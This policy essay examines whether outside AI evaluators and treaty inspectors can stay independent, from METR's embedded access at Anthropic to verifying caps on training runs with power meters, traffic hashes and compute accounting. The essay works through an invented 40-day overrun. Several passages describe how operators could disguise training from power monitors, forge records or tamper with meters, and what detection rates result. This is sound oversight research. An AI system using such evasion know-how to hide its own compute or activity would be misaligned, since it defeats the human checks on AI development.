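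Engineering colleges could also take a second sample from the same outlet a few days later, but a training run happens once, so a second team could check only the records and hardware that remained. Duflo and colleagues measured whether the audits were accurate, not whether doubters believed them. UNMOVIC's reports were accurate, but the United States and Britain still rejected them. The researchers also warn that their results may not apply to other industries or countries.

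Even so, the trial is good evidence that a party which chooses and pays its own auditor can get flattering reports despite formal rules against them. AI companies currently choose their outside evaluators, and at least one pays an evaluator directly.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted every leading AI company to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, the evaluators would check that the company followed its safety practices, report incidents and help assess training processes as well as finished models. Anthropic committed to this on its own, and Nolan (2026) described the access as permanent in *Anthropic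 grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. According to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*, Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, called it a great idea and promised "we will do the same".

Anthropic was already publishing hundreds of pages about the risks of its models, but Amodei conceded in the essay that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

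In October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, an American nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had begun work inside the company. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They may not see customer data, legally privileged documents or the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic worries about leaks of the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, though it will consider sharing details when there is a strong reason.

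Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require METR to remove material in narrow categories. METR can object in public without revealing what it removed. For an earlier review, METR read five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version of a risk report. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR tried to mark each conclusion that relied on evidence the public could not see.

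METR takes no money from Anthropic or any other AI company, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. Donations from individuals, foundations and public bodies fund it. METR therefore avoids the most direct pressure that auditors faced in Gujarat, where the factory paid the fee. But it still needs access to do this work, and Anthropic chose to grant it. Reuters had reported earlier the same week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. Anthropic became more open as the talks went on, so METR won its right to publish at least partly by bargaining with the company it evaluates.

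Other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing only the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It needs Anthropic's approval to publish, though Anthropic says it may expand SecureBio's rights later.

Anthropic also hired the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges in the announcement that there are no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying Accenture and thinks pooled or government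 funding would be better. Anthropic had earlier announced a separate partnership with Accenture and Amazon's cloud division to build AI products for businesses.

Anthropic's criteria for independence rule out evaluators who hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. Accenture has many other clients and could probably survive losing Anthropic. But Gujarat's audit teams could work for up to 15 factories a year and did not depend on any one of them either. They still had reason to be lenient, because other factories might hire them for their leniency.

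### OpenAI, the White House accord and Illinois

OpenAI had not presented a plan for its own embedded evaluators by mid-October, according to Tom's Hardware.

On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to have an independent auditor or evaluator assess whether its safety controls were working as intended. The auditor reports to an independent committee of the company's board, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and sets no single testing method. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the one-page text as voluntary, and Trump called the approach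 "self-policing".

A board that received a bad report could order the company to fix the problem. Other governments would learn of the problem only if somebody released the report.

| Arrangement | Who selects the evaluators? | Who pays? | What may they see? | May they publish without permission? | Who can end their access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors | Most of what Anthropic's risk assessors see | Yes, apart from required redactions | Unknown |
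| SecureBio at Anthropic | Anthropic | Unknown | Material for a narrow review | No | Unknown |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Less than METR for now | Weaker rights than METR's; details unknown | Unknown |
| Evaluators at OpenAI | OpenAI | Unknown | Employee-like access, if OpenAI keeps its promise | Unknown | Unknown |
| Auditor under the White House accord | Each company | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

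The last column matters because a company that can dismiss an evaluator over an unfavorable report has some of the power that Gujarat's factories had over their auditors. Anthropic made its commitment voluntarily. In November, Amodei proposed legislation that would include embedded evaluators as well as testing and auditing (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026).

States have also been legislating. The Decoder reports that Anthropic backed SB 315 in Illinois and transparency bills in California and New York. A state law can make audits compulsory, whereas the White House accord does not. But audits were also compulsory in Gujarat, where auditors whom the factories chose and paid filed false reports. The same questions therefore apply to an audit under SB 315 as to the voluntary arrangements in the table.

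### Independent of the company, but not of the government

Embedded evaluators are meant to reassure people who distrust an AI company. Inspectors under an international agreement would also have to reassure governments that distrust the company's home state.

Suppose the United States and China agreed to limit training runs, and Washington offered METR's reports as evidence that Anthropic was complying. Beijing might accept that Anthropic had not bought METR's favour and still doubt the reports. METR is an American organisation, and its donors include the British government's AI Security Institute. If Washington wanted to hide a large training run for military reasons, it might pressure both Anthropic and METR to keep quiet. Argentina and Brazil avoid this problem by barring each country's nationals from inspecting its plants.

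Government funding would not solve this problem either. The central pool in Gujarat worked partly because the money came from researchers who wanted accurate readings. If the state had owned the factories and run the pool, the auditors would still have worked for the party they were checking. The government funding that Anthropic prefers could make evaluators less dependent on Anthropic but more dependent on the US government. When governments paid UNSCOM's professional staff, Iraq could accuse the inspectors of serving those governments.

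When a foreign rival reads a report, the company and its government may also want the same thing from it. Amodei supports slowing AI development, but he writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". A Chinese official who read that would have reason to ask whether the American evaluators, their government and the company were on the same side.

Beijing could still take seriously an American report that an American company had exceeded a limit, since Washington would hardly have ordered it.

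## Safeguards for inspecting a training run

The American and Chinese governments would each want evidence from the data centre itself before believing that the other country's companies had stayed under a limit. The safeguards around that evidence have to suit the inspectors' work there.

### What a team at a data centre would do

The team would start by counting the site's chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave, as Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. On later visits, the team would check the cameras and any seals on the equipment. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable", but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot monitor a site continuously. Instruments would have to monitor the site between visits.

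A power meter is one such instrument. When thousands of chips train a model together, they compute, pause to exchange results and compute again, about once a second, and the building's power use rises and falls with this cycle. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter designed to detect this rhythm. It caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs in five-minute readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The best disguise tested hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute readings, but a full day of readings still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small-scale tests, the disguise made training need 93–267% more computation. These results come from a model of a data centre's power use, not from a real site, and other work with a similar rhythm would also set off the alarm.

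Network records can help show what the chips were doing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device on the link between a data centre and the outside world that would take a hash of all the traffic and record the time. A hash is a short code computed from data, and it changes if the data changes. The operator would later have to show that its declared work accounts for the traffic.

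Inspectors could then rerun random samples of the declared work on separate computers and compare the results. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, warn that an operator might fake records well enough to pass a simple rerun. The paper therefore adds a further test called compute accounting. Inspectors use meters to measure how many hours the chips were active, calculate how many the declared work needed, and check that the difference is too small for a large secret run. To protect secrets, inspectors could read the meters' logs on site while the owner's staff watch, as IAEA inspectors do. The owner could also examine a random sample of the meters to make sure they only measure chip activity.

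### Ten unexplained days

Consider an invented case. An agreement caps training runs at 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. An American company declares a 30-day run on 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a top speed of 989 teraFLOP/s, or 989 trillion operations a second. The company says the run used 40% of that speed on average. The declared run therefore comes to:

20,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 30 days × 86,400 seconds ≈ 2.05 × 10^25 FLOP

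The inspectors find the right number of chips, but the power records show a pattern typical of training for 40 days. At the same speed, 40 days of training would use about 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, or 9% over the cap.

The extra ten days might be a violation. The company might instead have repeated work it lost in a crash, trained a smaller model that the agreement allows, or run something else that the meter misclassified as training.

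Power readings alone could not settle the question. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham measured an older Nvidia chip, the A100, and found that a power meter could miss hidden computation equal to at least 41% of the chip's full capacity, and possibly as much as 116%. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster kind of arithmetic than the declared work. Rerunning the declared work, combined with several other strict conditions, lowered the upper limit from 116% to about 6%. The ten disputed days amount to 10% of the invented site's capacity over 40 days, so inspectors could detect them only under conditions close to these. Nobody has yet shown that results from single chips hold for a whole building.

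The company's claim about speed matters as much as the number of days. Baker and colleagues report that training commonly uses around 50% of the chips' top speed. At 50%, even the declared 30 days would exceed the cap, at about 2.56 × 10^25 FLOP. At 36%, all 40 days would stay within it, at about 2.46 × 10^25. Inspectors would need the training records to work out which figure is right. Negotiators would need to decide in advance how to treat a result this close to the limit.

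If the company says it spent all ten of the disputed extra days serving customers, inspectors could check by rerunning the work from five separate minutes picked at random. At 40% of top speed, the company would have had to train for about 6.6 of those days to exceed the cap. If it did, the chance that none of the five minutes included training would be only about 1 in 200. Rerunning one minute's work by 20,000 chips would take 20 minutes on 1,000 similar chips, so all five reruns would take less than two hours. This assumes that the records are complete and that a rerun would expose a false label.

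The meter would show training continuing on day 31. At the declared speed, the run would pass the cap about halfway through day 37, so governments that learned of the problem at once would have about six and a half days to prevent a violation.

### One discrepancy, three chains of command

The same readings could come from Chinese inspectors working for their own government, from an international agency's staff or from a joint American and Chinese team.

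| Question | National inspectors | Secretariat inspectors | Joint team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the readings first? | The Chinese government and the American escorts | The agency's head and the company | Both governments |
| Who can delay or alter the report? | The inspectors' ministry | The agency's head, and governments with power over the head | Either side, if the report needs both signatures |
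| Who would probably believe a reported violation? | China, and governments that already trust it | Most governments with no stake in the dispute | Nearly everyone, if both sides signed |

The Chinese inspectors could send the readings to Beijing the same evening. Their ministry might shelve them to protect a trade deal, or publish them without the company's explanation. If an American escort had signed the meter log, as escorts did under the INF Treaty, Washington could hardly deny that the log showed 40 days, but it could still deny that the last ten were spent on training. A third government would then have to choose between accounts from two governments that each had a stake in the dispute.

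Inspectors from an international agency would report to its head, who might give the company a week to explain. That would be fair to the company, but the run could pass the cap during that week. The head might also call the ten days "unexplained" instead of "inconsistent with the declaration", to keep the company cooperating. No government would need to order this, just as none ordered UNSCOM to write its favourable report in 1995. Other governments would probably trust the agency more than they would trust China, though Beijing would want to see the readings for itself.

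On a joint team, the American inspector might keep asking for one more test, and if the report required both signatures, those requests could delay it indefinitely. If the American did sign, the report would be the most persuasive of the three, because Washington would have had strong reason to prevent it.

### Ranking the safeguards

Baker and colleagues discuss how to verify an agreement but not which organisations should do it, so any ranking of institutional safeguards for AI is a judgement based mainly on the experience of older inspectorates. The order below reflects how training runs differ from most of what those bodies checked: the secrets are more valuable, a run may last only weeks, and few states can carry out the largest ones.

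| Rank | Safeguard | Failure it prevents | Main cost | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Protection of model weights and trade secrets | A government keeps inspectors out because it fears theft | Secure rooms and equipment at every site | Outsiders see less of the evidence |
| 2 | Sealed evidence that all parties can check | Someone changes the records later | Recording devices and long-term storage | A seal does not prove that the original record was true |
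| 3 | Simultaneous reports with recorded dissent | A superior or a rival holds back the report | Less time to correct mistakes | A false alarm could start a crisis |
| 4 | Site selection by rule or lot | A powerful state or its allies block a visit | Many visits that find nothing | Governments will fight over the rule |
| 5 | Bounded refusal of inspectors | A host removes the few real experts | Hosts must admit some people they distrust | An inspector may be a spy |
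| 6 | Limits on secondment and later jobs | Inspectors try to please a government or a future employer | Much higher salaries | The best candidates may stay away |
| 7 | Intelligence accepted but not passed back | Governments use inspectors to spy | Agencies do not learn which tips were wrong | Agencies may share less |
| 8 | Protected appointment and tenure of the head | A government removes the head over an unwelcome finding | A poor head is hard to replace | Rival powers may not agree on anyone |
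| 9 | Assessed funding | Donors use money as leverage | Members must pay for inspections they dislike | A large contributor can still refuse to pay |

### Protecting secrets and sealing evidence

A model's weights, the parameters set during training, fit in a file that a thief could copy. A government that expects inspectors to take this data home will not let them in, which makes the other safeguards useless.

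In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI, Naci Cankaya proposes keeping all confidential data in the building. Devices on the network would send hashes to both sides, while the operator kept the original data. The inspecting side could later pick hashes at random, and the operator would have to feed the matching data into computers in a closed room at the site. Those computers would rerun the work and release only a short result in an agreed form.

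Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. At $30,000 a chip, a price Baker and colleagues use, the 20,000 chips in the invented case would cost $600 million. The equipment would then have to cost less than $60 million, and ideally less than $6 million.

Both governments would hold the hashes from the day the work was done, so the company could not write new records for days 31 to 40 after inspectors became suspicious, and an inspector could not invent any. Under Cankaya's design, an operator that cannot produce data matching a hash fails the check. The hashes protect a finding even if one side thinks the inspectors are dishonest, which is why sealed evidence ranks above measures meant to keep inspectors honest.

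But governments outside the bargain would receive less information than the two main parties. They might see a hash and a verdict without being able to tell whether the computers in the closed room had worked properly. If an agency shared its power readings with every member, other governments could at least confirm for themselves that the site's power use had matched the pattern of a training run for 40 days.

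### Reports that nobody can hold back

In the invented case, inspectors might have to send the meter readings and chip count to both governments within 24 hours. The company's explanation and any disagreement among the inspectors could follow three days later. Both governments would have all of this before the run reached the cap, so they would not have to learn of a dispute from leaks, as the OPCW's members did over Douma.

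At such speed, governments may act on an error. Cankaya points out that a mismatch could be due to cheating, a hardware fault or a mistake in the checking software, and that the mismatch alone is not enough to tell which. If a cheat can blame malfunctions, detection will not deter it. But if the other side treats every malfunction as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse. The deadlines should therefore apply to findings, and governments should have more time to judge compliance.

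According to Baker and colleagues, governments facing ambiguous evidence could ask for clarification, investigate further, demand more intrusive checks or a temporary pause, or impose partial penalties. A pause would suit the invented case best, because it would stop the run before it reached the cap while inspectors examined the records. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, idling 20,000 chips would cost about $960,000 a day. Companies would accept pauses more readily if the agreement compensated those that turned out to be innocent.

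### Choosing sites and inspectors

A lottery would be too slow to catch most short violations. If inspectors drew ten of 100 declared sites each month, a 40-day violation would span one or two draws, so the chance of a visit during the run would be 10% or 19%.

A rule that triggered visits automatically could work faster, for example by requiring inspectors to visit within two days whenever a meter showed training outside the declared dates. In the invented case, they would arrive by day 33. Kimpson and colleagues used a false-alarm rate of 0.1% for a full day's readings. At that rate, an agency that tested 100 sites separately every day would have about 37 false alarms a year. That looks manageable beside the IAEA's annual verification activities, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues put at about 3,000. The false-alarm rate comes from a simulation, though, and a real network might do worse.

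A lottery would still be useful for checking the meters, cameras and seals. Operators would have to keep all of them in order because they could not predict which site the inspectors would visit.

Limits on refusing inspectors would stop a government from excluding the few people who understand very large training runs, as Iran excluded the IAEA's enrichment experts. An AI agreement could let each government reject, say, five of 30 qualified specialists a year, and then draw the team by lot from the other 25. Governments could reasonably object that a specialist who studies a rival's training code may remember a useful technique, which no search on leaving would detect. The closed room would reduce this risk, since the computers could do most of the examination.

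### Recruitment and pay

Inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn far less than senior AI engineers, so an agency that limited secondment would have to find another way to attract specialists.

Limiting inspectors' later jobs makes recruitment even harder. An inspector who hopes to work for an AI company has some reason to go easy on it, just as Gujarat's auditors had reason to please factories that might hire them. A two-year ban on joining any inspected company would remove much of that temptation. But someone who would otherwise earn $500,000 a year could lose up to $1 million, and few people would accept this unless the agency made up the loss.

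Paying market salaries to a small group of specialists would be affordable. Fifty specialists at $1 million each would cost $50 million a year, which is more than the $25–30 million a year UNSCOM cost, but only about a twelfth of the price of the chips at the invented site. The agency could also use technicians on ordinary salaries to count chips, check seals and read meters. The harder objection is political, since governments may refuse to pay an international official several times what their own ministers earn.

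Money would not keep specialists up to date. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months. An inspector who spent five years away from the industry might no longer know how companies train their models. The agency could bring in people from industry for shorter terms, but they would then return to companies with an interest in what they had seen.

Inspectors who kept their jobs at home and checked only the other country's sites, as ABACC's do, would stay up to date. But this arrangement would do little to protect Chinese secrets, because an American engineer might go back to work for a direct competitor of the inspected company.

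### Why independence from donors ranks low

The safeguards at the bottom of the table protect an agency from its members. They would matter greatly under a broad treaty with a permanent secretariat, where protection for the agency's head might belong near the top. The United States removed José Bustani as head of the OPCW when he had three years left to serve. A single long term, with dismissal only for misconduct after an independent hearing, would have made that much harder.

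An agreement built mainly around the United States and China would gain less from such rules, because either country could cripple it by leaving, however secure the head's job was. Assessed funding has the same weakness, because a formula for dividing the costs would not replace the money if two countries paid most of the budget and one stopped. A reserve equal to a year's spending, which members paid in advance, would help more. Timing matters too, because threats to a budget or a reappointment usually take months to have an effect, while the invented run passes its cap in less than six weeks.

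Intelligence ranks only slightly higher because inspectors would not need a secret tip to see the discrepancy at a declared site. Tips would matter far more in a search for hidden data centres. A ban on passing information back would protect the inspectors from the charge that damaged UNSCOM, but the agencies supplying the tips would get little in return, though they could learn which sites the inspectors had visited and read the published findings.

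### Could hardware replace trust in inspectors?

Tamper-resistant devices that recorded everything the chips did would make it harder for inspectors to lie. If equipment from both governments had recorded 40 days of training, no inspector could credibly report 30. But it would still matter whom the inspectors served, because somebody would have to install the equipment, guard it and check that it still worked.

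One approach is to build the recording into the AI chips. Baker and colleagues think that today's chips are unlikely to be secure enough, and that people have repeatedly defeated the security features of leading companies' hardware. The Chinese government also has little reason to trust a chip designed in California to record a Californian company's training runs accurately. If the security proved inadequate, governments might have to replace millions of chips, and four million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

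Separate devices would be cheaper, but their makers would face the same distrust. According to Cankaya, nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both rivals can trust, and have succeeded only with very simple circuits. His design therefore avoids shared processors. Each side would bring its own computer, and both would receive the same data through optical parts simple enough for either side to inspect.

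He still expects the site to need access controls, cameras or guards, and random inspections for the foreseeable future. He also suggests the inspected party could require teams whose members have different backgrounds and watch one another.

Both sides' computers would have to agree before a result left the closed room. If they disagreed, no result would be released and an investigation would follow. This deadlock resembles the tied votes in Korea, except that both sides would at least know the computers had disagreed. People would carry out the investigation, so their chain of command would matter again.

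Repeated checks can reduce how much depends on any one inspector. Suppose a disloyal inspector has interfered with five of a site's 50 meters. A colleague who examines ten at random and always recognises tampering has a 31% chance of missing all five. With three separate checks of this kind, the chance that every check misses them falls to about 3%. This calculation holds only if the colleagues are loyal, or at least loyal to different governments.

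Governments that wanted an agreement soon would have to rely even more on people. Harack and colleagues think states could verify the regulation of AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort to build and install special-purpose hardware. Scher and Thiergart argue that inspectors with more physical access can often make up for technology that isn't ready. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would have chips switched off wherever the available methods could not provide enough assurance. Inspectors, or other approved methods, would continuously verify that the chips stayed off. As a precedent for constant supervision, MIRI cites American slaughterhouses, which may not operate unless federal inspectors are present.

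Some of the best evidence may also come from employees. Baker and colleagues suggest that companies regularly send relevant staff to a building secured by the inspecting side, where they could speak in private. Every visit would be the same length, so that an employee who reported a violation would not stand out. But no device could stop the inspector who heard the report from telling the company who made it.
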